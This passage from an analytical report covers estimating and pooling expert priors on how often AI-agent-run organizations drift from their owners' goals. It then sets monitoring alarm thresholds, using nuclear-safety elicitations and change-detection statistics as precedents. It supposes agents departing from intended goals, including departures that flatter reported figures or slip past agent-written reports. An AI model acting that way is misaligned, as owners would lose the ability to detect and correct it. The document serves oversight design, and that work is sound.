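| If so, the departure lasts at least 90 days | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Drifted organizations per 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 40 |

These two experts' overall estimates differ 40-fold, but they nearly agree on the first step, how often trouble begins. Settling that step alone would still leave a 32-fold gap. If the auditor adopted only the researcher's answer to the third step, how quickly somebody stops a serious departure, the auditor's rate would rise from 5 to 80 per 1,000 and the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. The experts should therefore spend their time on the third step.

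At that step, a facilitator can check the answers against the yearly outside audit in the model question. If a departure is equally likely to begin at any time, the next audit has only about a 25% chance of falling within 90 days, so even a perfect audit would leave about 75% of departures in place for that long. To arrive at 5%, the invented auditor must therefore assume that the owners stop more than nine in ten of the rest, using monthly reports that agents wrote. The auditor might argue that lost customers or missing cash would alert the owners. The researcher could reply that some departures improve the figures, as a discriminatory lending plan might.

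They could then agree on a test in which researchers plant known departures in simulated companies and measure how long owners who see only the monthly reports take to notice. This would address the step that accounts for most of the disagreement, though it would not measure the base rate of drift. If both experts predicted the result beforehand, the test could also serve as a calibration question.

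Estimating a probability in steps has its own biases. Experts may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and they may avoid extreme probabilities even where these are justified. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six steps gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the overall probability. The analyst should therefore also ask for the overall rate, and go back to the expert if the two answers differ widely.

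The steps must also cover every way drift can happen. Normalization of deviance may have no clear beginning, because each change is small enough to seem acceptable. An expert who thinks of drift as an agent suddenly adopting a new goal would leave such cases out of the first step and estimate too low a rate.

### Who counts as an expert

Because the professions disagree, the choice of panel partly determines the prior. In the invented example, the average of the medians is 85 per 1,000 with one expert from each profession. It falls to 45 with four auditors, one scholar and one alignment researcher, and rises to 143 with four alignment researchers, one auditor and one scholar, although no expert has changed an answer. The choice of experts within a profession also matters, since two scholars from the same side of the accident dispute do not represent their field.

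The results of AI expert surveys depend heavily on who is recruited. Field's survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. About one in ten responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. In the adversarial collaboration, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. METR invited people with either technical experience or experience in forecasting AI, and warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. These choices are defensible for a study of disagreement, but an average across such a group is hard to interpret as a prior.

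The analyst should publish the criteria for membership before inviting anyone, and report how many people from each profession declined. The panel could also include someone who has owned an AI-run organization, such as Ratliff or Klous. People in the three professions don't routinely see what an owner notices and how soon, which was the deciding step in the invented example. Owners would be biased too, because they know only about the departures they noticed.

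Colleagues may share opinions as well as evidence. Rosenberg et al. found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg's team thinks this is mainly because people expect their peers to respond to new information, but deference could play a part. Five alignment researchers from one laboratory may tell the analyst little more than one would, so the analyst should recruit from different employers and social circles.

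## Combining the divergent priors

Suppose the analyst has balanced the invented panel and cleared up every misunderstanding, but the medians are still 5, 50 and 200 drifted organizations per 1,000. An alarm needs a single prior, so the analyst has to pool the answers, which means combining the experts' probabilities or distributions by a fixed rule. An analyst who uses performance weights still has to choose a rule, because the weights can be used with several. For simplicity, the examples below give each profession the same weight.

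### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. For the invented panel this is (0.5% + 5% + 20%) / 3, or 8.5%.

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. With three experts, the analyst multiplies their odds and takes the cube root:

(1/199 × 1/19 × 1/4)^(1/3) = (1/15,124)^(1/3) ≈ 1/24.7

Odds of 1 to 24.7 are a probability of 3.9%.

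Median pooling takes the middle answer, which is 5%. To see how the rules differ, suppose one expert had given a more extreme answer.

| Invented answers, drifted organizations per 1,000 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 50 and 200 | 8.5% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 0.001, 50 and 200 | 8.3% | 0.24% | 5% |
| 5, 50 and 600 | 21.8% | 6.8% | 5% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes if the auditor's answer falls to one in a million, but it more than doubles if the alignment researcher's answer triples. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low answers. One near-zero answer cuts it by a factor of 16, and an answer of exactly zero would make the pooled prior zero, which no alarm could raise. The median is robust to both extremes, but it reflects only the organizational scholar's answer.

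Linear pooling also gives the same total probability of drift when drift is split into categories. Suppose the analyst asks separately about drift that an audit would find and drift that it would miss. In cases per 1,000, the auditor splits 5 into 4 and 1, the scholar splits 50 into 25 and 25, and the researcher splits 200 into 40 and 160. Linear pooling still gives a total of 8.5%. Although each expert's total is unchanged, logarithmic pooling of the three possible outcomes (sound, found and missed) lowers the pooled total from 3.9% to 3.4%.

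All three rules give a result within the range of the experts' answers, but the evidence sometimes supports a result outside it. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, describes an example by the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. The chance of rain is 50% before anyone looks at the weather, and every forecaster then says 55%. If two forecasters have independent evidence, the chance should be about 60%, and with ten it should be close to 90%. On a drift panel, most experts will have read the same evidence file, so combining their answers as if their evidence were independent would count much of it several times.

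### Pooling before or after an alarm

Suppose the invented alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 20, goes off. The analyst could pool the three priors and then update the result by Bayes's rule, or have each expert update first and then pool the posteriors. With linear pooling, the probability of drift is 65% if the analyst pools first and 48% if the experts update first. With logarithmic pooling it is 45% either way, because multiplying everyone's odds by 20 also multiplies their geometric mean by 20. The median gives 51% either way, but only because this panel has an odd number of members and the question has just two possible answers. Of the three rules, only logarithmic pooling always gives the same result in either order.

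Linear pooling gives 65% if the panel meets before the alarm and 48% if it meets afterward, because the alarm is evidence about which expert is right. If the researcher is right about the rate, about 19% of organizations will set off the alarm, compared with about 4% if the auditor is right. A manager who began by giving each of the three experts a one-in-three chance of being right should now give the researcher 61% and the auditor 14%. Applying Bayes's rule to the pooled prior makes this adjustment, while averaging the updated answers with the old weights leaves it out. An analyst who uses linear pooling should therefore pool first. The dependence on order is often used as an argument for logarithmic pooling because it seems odd, but here it reflects what the alarm reveals about the experts.

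### Counting people or professions

If every panelist counts equally, the largest profession can decide the result. The table applies the other two rules to the earlier example of an unbalanced panel, again using invented answers and assuming that everyone in a profession gives the same one.

| Invented panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four auditors, one scholar, one researcher | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
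| One auditor, one scholar, four researchers | 14.3% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Either panel, with equal weight for each profession | 8.5% | 3.9% | 5% |

The median resists extreme answers but is the most sensitive to the panel's membership. It becomes the majority's answer, so the prior changes by a factor of 40 depending on which experts accepted the invitation.

The analyst can avoid this by pooling the answers within each profession and then pooling the three results with equal weights. This makes sense if members of a profession mostly share the same evidence, so that a fourth auditor adds little to the first three. But it gives a lone scholar as much influence as four auditors together. The result also depends on how the professions are divided, so anyone who gets forensic accountants counted as a separate profession gives people with an auditing background a second vote. The analyst should therefore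 fix the groups, as well as the rule, before seeing any answers.

### Averaging percentiles and averaging distributions

When experts give distributions instead of the single numbers used so far, the analyst can average them in two ways. The first is to average the percentiles, so that the pooled 95th percentile is the average of the experts' 95th percentiles. The second is to choose a rate, such as 100 per 1,000, and average the probabilities the experts assign to rates below it. On a graph of cumulative probability against the rate, the first method averages the curves horizontally and the second averages them vertically.

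The invented panel's 90% ranges, per 1,000, were 1 to 60 (auditor), 10 to 200 (scholar) and 150 to 250 (researcher). Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 54 to 170, which excludes the auditor's median of 5 and the researcher's median of 200. Averaging the distributions gives a range of 1.8 to 242, which includes both medians.

The first range is too narrow because it reflects the experts' average uncertainty but not their disagreement. Brothers notes that leaving out the spread between experts narrows a pooled distribution, and thinks the right method depends on the circumstances. For drift, the analyst should include the spread. If the auditor and the researcher disagree about the rate of drift, at least one of them must be wrong, and the pooled distribution has to allow for either possibility.

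### Why an alarm needs the mean

After pooling the distributions, the analyst has to choose one number from the result. For an alarm in one organization drawn at random, that number should be the mean. If the rate were known to be *r*, the probability that this organization has drifted would be *r*. When the rate is uncertain, the probability is the average of the possible rates, each weighted by how probable it is, which is the mean of the distribution.

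The median can be much lower. Suppose the distribution of the base rate has a lognormal shape, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, with a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of 20%. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then

σ = ln(20%/1%) / 1.645 = 1.82

and the mean of a lognormal distribution is

median × exp(σ²/2) = 1% × exp(1.66) ≈ 5.3%

A lognormal has no upper limit, so this one gives a small probability to rates above 100%. Truncating it at 100% lowers the mean to about 4%, which is still four times the median.

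Rates above 20% have a probability of less than 5% in this example but contribute more than two-fifths of the mean. The pooled prior therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution experts know least about. Asking them what would have to be true for a fifth of all organizations to drift is probably a better use of an hour than refining the median.

Linear pooling suits this use of the mean because the mean of the pooled distribution equals the average of the experts' means. For the invented panel, that mean is 10.1%, which is higher than the 8.5% average of the experts' medians, mainly because the auditor's and scholar's distributions have long upper tails.

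Some purposes require the whole distribution, not just the mean. For example, a regulator responsible for 1,000 organizations may have investigators for only 100, and will want to know how likely it is that 200 have drifted.

### Pipe breaks that had not happened

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar problem with loss-of-coolant accidents, in which cooling water escapes from a reactor through a broken pipe or another failed part. Only small ones had occurred. Engineers nevertheless had to design emergency cooling systems for a sudden complete break of the largest pipe, which specialists considered extremely unlikely. The NRC wanted to know how the frequency of breaks fell with size, so that it could relax the requirements for the rarest ones.

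*Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) describes how the NRC elicited estimates from 12 experts. NRC staff first tried out the questions on colleagues. The panel then met to agree on the issues, practise giving numbers and define some base cases, which were well-specified conditions that could cause a break. Four members estimated how often these would occur. Working alone, the panelists then estimated the ratio of other failures' frequencies to those of the base cases, giving a middle value and 5% and 95% bounds for each ratio. Each panelist defended these answers in a day-long interview and could revise them after a final group meeting. Some answered for only one of the two US reactor types, boiling-water and pressurized-water.

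The analysts calculated each expert's overall frequencies and combined them using geometric means. They also widened the ranges of experts who were more confident than the panel as a whole. Widening the ranges at most roughly doubled the pooled means, and the choice of pooling rule had a much larger effect. The table shows the results for breaks wider than 7 inches in boiling-water reactors, one of the cases where the rules differed most.

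| Breaks per million reactor-years | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the experts' figures | 0.086 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Arithmetic mean of the experts' figures | 1.6 | 52 | 260 | 1,000 |
| Average of the experts' distributions | 0.032 | 1.4 | 260 | 650 |

The mean was 36 times higher with arithmetic than with geometric averaging. (Before the adjustment for overconfidence, the ratio was 41.) Most of this difference came from one panelist, who feared that a certain kind of corrosion cracking would break the large recirculation pipes and gave a frequency about 100 times higher than the others did. For the smallest breaks, where the experts had more experience to draw on, the two means differed by a factor of about two.

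The last two rows show again that averaging percentiles gives a different result from averaging distributions. Their means are equal, but the median is 52 when percentiles are averaged and 1.4 when distributions are averaged, because the high estimate raises the average of the medians but barely changes the median of the combined distribution.

Brothers, who reviewed a draft for the NRC, thought that no rule suits every case but that the geometric mean was reasonable here. In one of Brothers's examples, five experts give about one in a million and a sixth gives 100 in a million. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 in a million, and the geometric mean is 2.25, much closer to the majority. The smaller figure avoids needless expense if the sixth expert is wrong, but we don't know whether that expert is wrong. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is 17.5 in a million,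 and the geometric mean understates it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (2005), a letter to the NRC's chairman, pointed out that two earlier NRC reports had averaged the experts' distributions and that geometric averaging was less cautious. It suggested that the NRC avoid the dispute by calculating the break size expected once in 100,000 years under every method and setting its threshold above the largest.

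For boiling-water reactors, interpolating between the published mean frequencies puts that size at about 6 inches with geometric averaging and between 15 and 16 inches with arithmetic averaging. A 36-fold disagreement about frequency becomes less than a threefold disagreement about pipe diameter, which a safety margin can cover. The NRC did not recommend one set of frequencies for all uses. Its staff considered the results of all the methods, not just the geometric means, when they chose the threshold, which they call the transition break size.

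The NRC proposed a rule based on this threshold in 2009 but never finalized it. It has since returned to the idea. *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size* (2026), a draft guide the NRC issued in July, still uses a frequency of one in 100,000 per year and cites NUREG-1829 as part of the technical basis. It defines the threshold by the size of particular pipes, for example the largest pipe outside the main loop in the cooling circuit of a pressurized-water reactor. Because the experts estimated averages for all US plants, each operator also has to show that the estimates apply to its plant.

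In *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008) chose the geometric means of the same estimates for the NRC's computer models of plant risk, because those models are meant to use typical values. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice for describing a typical expert's opinion, but a drift alarm needs the probability that an organization has drifted, and a typical opinion may be too low for that.

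Later evidence has not settled who was right. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (2025), used 20 more years of operating experience and found frequencies at least ten times lower for breaks of about 7 inches or more. They attribute the fall to better materials, more inspections and other improvements. But to estimate the frequency of large breaks from cracks and leaks, they used probabilities derived from the geometric means in NUREG-1829, so their result cannot show that geometric averaging was the right choice.

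### One expert who dominated the earthquake estimates

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked experts to estimate earthquake hazards in the eastern United States for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study produced a hazard curve for each site, which gives the yearly probability of shaking stronger than any given level. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, ran a similar study, and the two studies produced very different mean curves.

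One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, identified as expert 5, accounted for much of the mean at some sites. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991*, this expert had adapted measurements from the western United States, and critics questioned both the assumptions and the fit to eastern earthquakes. A working group at the US Department of Energy (DOE) concluded that results dominated by expert 5 should not determine how strong an earthquake engineers plan for. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* explains that the group left out expert 5 when it corrected the mean, partly because this brought the figures closer to new draft results for the Savannah River nuclear site. By then Livermore had questioned its experts more carefully about their uncertainty, and expert 5 had changed the model.

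Using the median was another way to limit one expert's influence. In a study of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Livermore's Jean Savy recommended median hazard estimates for design. But the median has the same drawback here as for drift, because it would barely change if a minority of experts had good reason to expect much stronger shaking.

The NRC, DOE and EPRI then sponsored a committee to advise on future studies. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concentrated on how experts reach their estimates. They defined four levels of study, of increasing cost and complexity. At the highest level, a technical facilitator/integrator leads the experts through a structured exchange and is responsible for combining their judgments. In a trial workshop on ground motion, Budnitz and colleagues had proponents present their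 models and collected the experts' estimates before, during and after the discussion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes their method for the final combination as an arithmetic average of the experts' distributions.

The committee's approach is better than excluding an expert after seeing their effect on the mean, because an analyst who can do that could remove any inconvenient answer. On a drift panel, the facilitator could tell an expert before the final round that their upper tail accounts for most of the pooled mean, and ask them to defend it to the others. If the expert finds a mistake, they can correct the estimate. If they convince the others, the high mean no longer depends on one person. If neither happens, the high estimate should stay in the pool.

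### Should there be a single prior?

The usual argument for one prior is that a manager who switches between priors can act inconsistently. Suppose a weak alarm has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a strong one 20. With the prior invented for the researchers, the weak alarm gives a 56% chance of drift. With the auditors' prior, the strong alarm gives 9%. A manager who used the first prior on Monday and the second on Tuesday might investigate the weak alarm and ignore the strong one.

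This argument shows that each decision maker should use one prior consistently, but not that all decision makers should use the same one or that a panel has a single opinion to report. Brothers cites Peter Morris's objection that only individuals can hold beliefs, so a group has no probability of its own. Glenn Shafer replied that one person can be as divided as a group. His reply seems enough to justify pooling as a practical tool, since a manager who has listened to three experts may well be undecided between them. But the pooled number then reflects the manager's judgment about how far to trust each expert, and the manager should be able to see the experts' separate answers.

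Combining a set of priors into a single number also loses information. A prior of 8.5% could come from three professions that all know the rate to be 8.5%, or from averaging the invented panel's 0.5%, 5% and 20%. Both give the same probability of drift after a first alarm. But if the professions disagree, that alarm is a reason to trust the researchers more, which raises the prior for the next organization from 8.5% to about 14%. It stays at 8.5% if they all know the rate. Research into which profession is right would help only the divided panel.

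A set of priors doesn't settle whether to investigate when only some of the priors justify it, so the manager needs another rule. If any one prior is enough, the decision depends only on the highest estimate, and a company that sells monitoring tools would need just one sympathetic expert on the panel to trigger an investigation. If all the priors must justify it, the decision depends only on the lowest estimate. Following the majority amounts to using the median. Each of these rules still pools the priors, but in a way that is harder to examine than explicit pooling.

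It is probably best to publish each profession's distribution and use the mean of their linear pool for the alarm. The report should also show the logarithmic and median results, so that readers can see how much the prior depends on the pooling rule. A manager who has good reason to trust one profession more can change the weights, but should write down the new weights before the next alarm.

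## How far the alarm threshold moves with the prior

The choice of prior matters to a manager only if it changes which organizations the manager investigates. That depends on the alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which an investigation starts. The threshold varies by a factor of 50 across the invented panel's priors, but choosing the wrong prior often does much less harm than that range suggests.

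### Deriving the threshold

Investigating a sound organization incurs the cost of a false alarm, F. Leaving a drifted one alone incurs the cost of a miss, M, meaning the extra harm compared with investigating it now. If the probability of drift after reading the evidence is p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F with an investigation and p × M without one. An investigation is therefore worthwhile if

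p / (1 − p) > F / M

By Bayes's rule, the left side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Writing π for the prior and rearranging,

likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) / π] × (F / M)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years earlier. In that version, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(r + 1), where r is M/F. The examples from here on use an invented ratio, in which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, a manager should investigate when the probability of drift exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

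| Invented prior | Drifted per 1,000 | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5 | 19.9 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 39 | 2.5 |
| Organizational scholars | 50 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic mean | 85 | 1.1 |
| Alignment researchers | 200 | 0.4 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. The auditors therefore need strong evidence to justify an investigation, while the scholars need only weak evidence. The alignment researchers should investigate even without an alarm, unless the indicators are reassuring enough to bring the likelihood ratio below 0.4. With the arithmetic mean, almost any sign of trouble justifies an investigation.

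The threshold is proportional to the odds against drift, so doubling the prior odds halves the evidence needed. The auditors' and researchers' priors differ 40-fold, but their thresholds differ 50-fold, because odds of 1 to 4 are about 50 times odds of 1 to 199.

Even so, with the invented alarm that goes off in 80% of drifted organizations and 4% of sound ones, all three groups should investigate after an alarm and not otherwise. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20, which is above every threshold in the table, and silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.96, or 0.21, which is below them all.

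This agreement is fragile because the alarm's value of 20 barely exceeds the auditors' threshold of 19.9. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, rather than ten times, the auditors' threshold would be 22.1 and they should ignore the alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the researchers should investigate even without an alarm.

### What a wrong prior costs

Many indicators give a score rather than a simple alarm, and then different priors lead to different cut-offs. Suppose an invented score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in sound organizations and on 2 in drifted ones. The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the drifted curve at x divided by the height of the sound one:

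exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

A threshold of T therefore corresponds to a cut-off score of 1 + ln(T)/2. Because of the logarithm, a 50-fold change in the threshold moves the cut-off by only about two points. The table shows the expected cost per organization, in units of the cost of one false alarm, if the true rate of drift is 5%. The last column repeats the calculation for a better indicator, whose curves are four points apart.

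| Invented prior | Cut-off | Sound organizations above it | Drifted organizations above it | Expected cost | Expected cost, better indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, 0.5% | 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.055 |
| Scholars, 5% | 1.32 | 9% | 75% | 0.21 | 0.031 |
| Researchers, 20% | 0.54 | 29% | 93% | 0.32 | 0.043 |

The auditors' expected loss of 0.35, for example, is 0.95 × 0.006 for false alarms plus 0.05 × 10 × 0.69 for misses. The scholars' prior is correct here by assumption, so their 0.21 is the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve with this indicator. The auditors' error adds 0.14 and the researchers' adds 0.10. Both groups do better than a manager who never investigates, whose expected loss is 0.5, or one who investigates everybody, whose expected loss is 0.95.

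With the better indicator, the auditors' wrong prior adds only 0.024 to their loss, and the researchers' adds 0.012. The auditors' loss is still almost 80% higher than the scholars', but the absolute differences are much smaller. Engineers can therefore make the experts' disagreement less important by improving an indicator, even if they learn nothing about how common drift is.

Underestimating drift can lead to much larger losses than overestimating it. If the true rate is 20%, the auditors' cut-off gives a loss of 1.38 with the weaker indicator, compared with 0.38 for the best cut-off. If the true rate is 0.5%, the researchers' cut-off gives a loss of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the best cut-off. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting risk thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. These figures are good reason to distrust a very low prior. But a manager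 who deliberately exaggerates the prior counts the same caution twice, because the tenfold penalty for a miss already includes it.

### How many alarms are real

An alarm that detects more drift is not always more useful. Suppose another hypothetical alarm goes off in 90% of drifted organizations and 5% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is 18, so the auditors, who need a ratio of at least 19.9, should ignore it. With the auditors' prior, 8% of its alarms would be real, compared with 49% with the scholars' prior and 82% with the researchers'.

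Only 8% of alarms are real, and the auditors could raise that share much more by reducing false alarms than by detecting more drift. Even if the alarm detected every drifted organization, the share would rise only to 9%. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for hackers. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 come from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in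 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms.

Some of the detectors Axelsson reviewed came close to the required performance, but others had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The tolerable false-alarm rate rises in proportion to the assumed number of intrusions, which Axelsson acknowledged was subjective. The best-known version of the base-rate argument in computer security therefore depends on the same kind of guess as a prior for drift.

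The yearly rates of drift in the invented panel are much higher than 2 in 100,000, but if somebody reads the indicators every day, the daily rate is the relevant one. At the auditors' rate, about 1.4 sound organizations in 100,000 begin to drift on any given day. If the 5% false-alarm rate applied to each daily reading, a sound organization would set off the alarm about 18 times a year. Because drift lasts at least 90 days, a monitor can accumulate evidence instead of judging each day separately.

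### Monitoring over time

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The goal is to detect a change in a stream of data as soon as possible without too many false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's method raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. It was easy to use but slow to detect small changes because it ignored earlier measurements.

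Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the earlier measurements too. Each month, the monitor adds the logarithm of that month's likelihood ratio to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The alarm goes off when the total passes a fixed level. The total keeps falling back towards zero while the organization is sound, and tends to climb once it drifts. With natural logarithms, the total is in nats, and one nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

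CUSUM needs no prior. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed a minimax criterion for judging such methods. Among those that keep false alarms at least a chosen interval apart on average, the best has the shortest expected delay in the worst case. Lorden showed that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this criterion when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. Setting the alarm level to the natural logarithm of the chosen interval always keeps false alarms at least that far apart on average. If a board accepts one false alarm per organization every 100 years, or 1,200 months, the level is 7.1 nats. If evidence of drift accumulates at one nat a month, a rate invented for illustration, detection takes roughly seven months.

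The prior still affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Among 1,000 sound organizations, this rule produces up to ten false alarms a year. If 5 organizations drift each year and the monitor eventually detects them all, about a third of the alarms are real. If 50 drift, the share is about 83%, and if 200 drift, about 95%. A board can hardly judge whether 100 years between false alarms is sensible without some idea of which drift rate is closest to the true one. Lorden's criterion also measures delay under the least favourable history before the change, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this measure as pessimistic.

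Shiryaev's rule, from the 1960s, requires a prior: a fixed probability ρ that a sound organization starts to drift in any given month. Each month, the monitor first raises the probability of drift from p to p + (1 − p) × ρ, to allow for drift that starts that month, and then updates it with the month's likelihood ratio. The alarm goes off when the probability reaches 1 − α, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α. Shiryaev proved that this rule can achieve the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm if the readings are independent and the analyst knows their distributions before and after drift begins.

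A rough argument shows how much evidence the rule needs. With the auditors' prior, an organization drifts about once in 200 years. If only 1% of alarms may be false, false alarms must be about 100 times rarer than drift, or one in 20,000 years. That is about 240,000 months, and the natural logarithm of 240,000 is 12.4. In general, the evidence needed is roughly

log(1 / (αρ))

An analyst has to convert the yearly priors into monthly ones. The auditors' yearly 0.5% is about 0.042% a month, and the researchers' 20% is about 1.8%. With α at 1%, the auditors need 12.4 nats of evidence to raise an alarm, the scholars 10.1 and the researchers 8.6. If evidence accumulates at one nat a month, the auditors would wait nearly four months longer than the researchers.

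The formula overstates the delay when α is not very small. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated Shiryaev's rule with readings worth half a nat each and a 1% chance of change at every step. With α at 1%, the formula gives a delay of about 18 readings, but the simulated average was 13.9. With α at 1 in 100,000, the figures are about 32 and 27.6. The gap arises partly because chance fluctuations have usually raised the calculated probability a little before the change occurs. This should affect the auditors' and researchers' totals in much the same way, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than either total.

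The pace of evidence matters more. If the indicators supplied only a quarter of a nat a month, the same disagreement about the prior would shift the alarm by about 15 months, compared with less than one month at four nats a month. Nobody has measured this pace for drift. Shiryaev's rule and CUSUM also assume that the analyst knows how the indicator behaves in a drifted organization. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification* (Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2015) studies what happens to a close relative of Shiryaev's rule when that assumption is wrong, as it normally seems to be for drift.

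If the evidence is very weak, the prior alone can trigger Shiryaev's alarm. *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) shows that this danger arises when each reading supplies less than log(1/(1 − ρ)) nats, because the calculated probability of drift then tends to rise even in a sound organization. With the researchers' prior, this limit is only about 0.02 nats a month. With no evidence at all, their probability of drift would reach 9.1%, the level that justifies an investigation, after about five months. The scholars' would take 22 months and the auditors' 19 years. If no indicator worked, each group should probably want routine investigations at about these intervals.

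Halme and Koivunen's simulations suggest that the prior matters mainly because it affects where the manager sets the alarm level. They compared two versions of Shiryaev's rule, one with a prior of one change in 1,000 steps and the other with one in 50, but adjusted both to give one false alarm per 1,000 steps. Despite the 20-fold difference, the two performed similarly. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, though the other methods were faster when the change came later.

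### Ways to live with the disagreement

A manager may not need the experts to agree on a number. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023), de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues explain that a test can change a doctor's decision only if the prior lies between two break-even values. The doctor should not treat below the lower value even if the test is positive, and should treat above the upper value even if it is negative. For the invented alarm, whose likelihood ratio is 20, the break-even priors are about 0.5% and 32%, so the analyst could ask the experts only whether the rate lies between 5 and 324 per 1,000.

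Decisions about tuberculosis tests are a real example. In *The impact of improved detection and treatment of isoniazid resistant tuberculosis*, a modelling study, one test led to the least multi-drug-resistant tuberculosis when the prevalence of resistance to the drug isoniazid was at least 3%, and another test did when it was lower. A health ministry that wanted to minimize multi-drug-resistant cases would only need to know whether prevalence in its country was at least 3%. But the second test led to the fewest deaths in 56% of the study's simulations, so the break-even value depends on which harm the ministry wants to reduce.

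For drift, asking an expert only whether the rate is above or below a given value can also mislead, because the prior is the mean of the expert's distribution. The break-even prior for investigating without an alarm is 91 per 1,000. An expert who sees a 70% chance that the rate is 10 per 1,000 and a 30% chance that it is 400 will say that it is probably below 91, but the mean is 127. The analyst therefore still needs the whole distribution.

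Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024), in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, suggest another approach for diseases whose prevalence is highly uncertain. They measure how wrong the estimated prevalence could be before the error in interpreting a test became unacceptable. A manager who starts from the scholars' 5% could apply the same idea to the decision and find that following the invented alarm remains right even if the true rate is nearly ten times lower or six times higher. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how likely an error of that size is, and the result depends on the starting estimate.

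A manager can use minimax regret to choose a cut-off without a prior. Regret is the extra loss from a decision compared with the best one for the true rate, and the minimax cut-off is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the invented score with curves two points apart and any rate from 0.5% to 20%, that cut-off is about 1.11, and the regret is never much more than 0.10. Regret could reach 1.00 with the auditors' cut-off and 0.26 with the researchers'. A manager with a prior of 7.4%, which is close to the panel's arithmetic mean, would choose the same cut-off as minimax regret.

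The objection to minimax regret is that it uses only the most extreme estimates. If the highest estimate were 600 per 1,000 instead of 200, the cut-off would fall to about 0.55, the same as for a prior of 20%, no matter how many experts disagreed. Minimax regret is probably better as a check on a pooled prior than as a replacement for it.

A graded response reserves full investigations for strong evidence and uses cheaper checks for weaker evidence. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* similarly advises that patients with uncertain scores may need a better test or watchful waiting. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, and to ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. For drift, a manager could investigate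 when all three groups would, do nothing when none would, and otherwise have someone outside the organization check a sample of its records.

The weakness of this approach is that too many cases may fall in the middle. With the invented score, 29% of sound organizations and 62% of drifted ones would score between the researchers' cut-off and the auditors'. Detecting most drift would depend on the cheaper check, which may not be good enough if it relies on records written by the agents. With the better indicator, the shares fall to about 4% and 9%, which makes a graded response look much more attractive.

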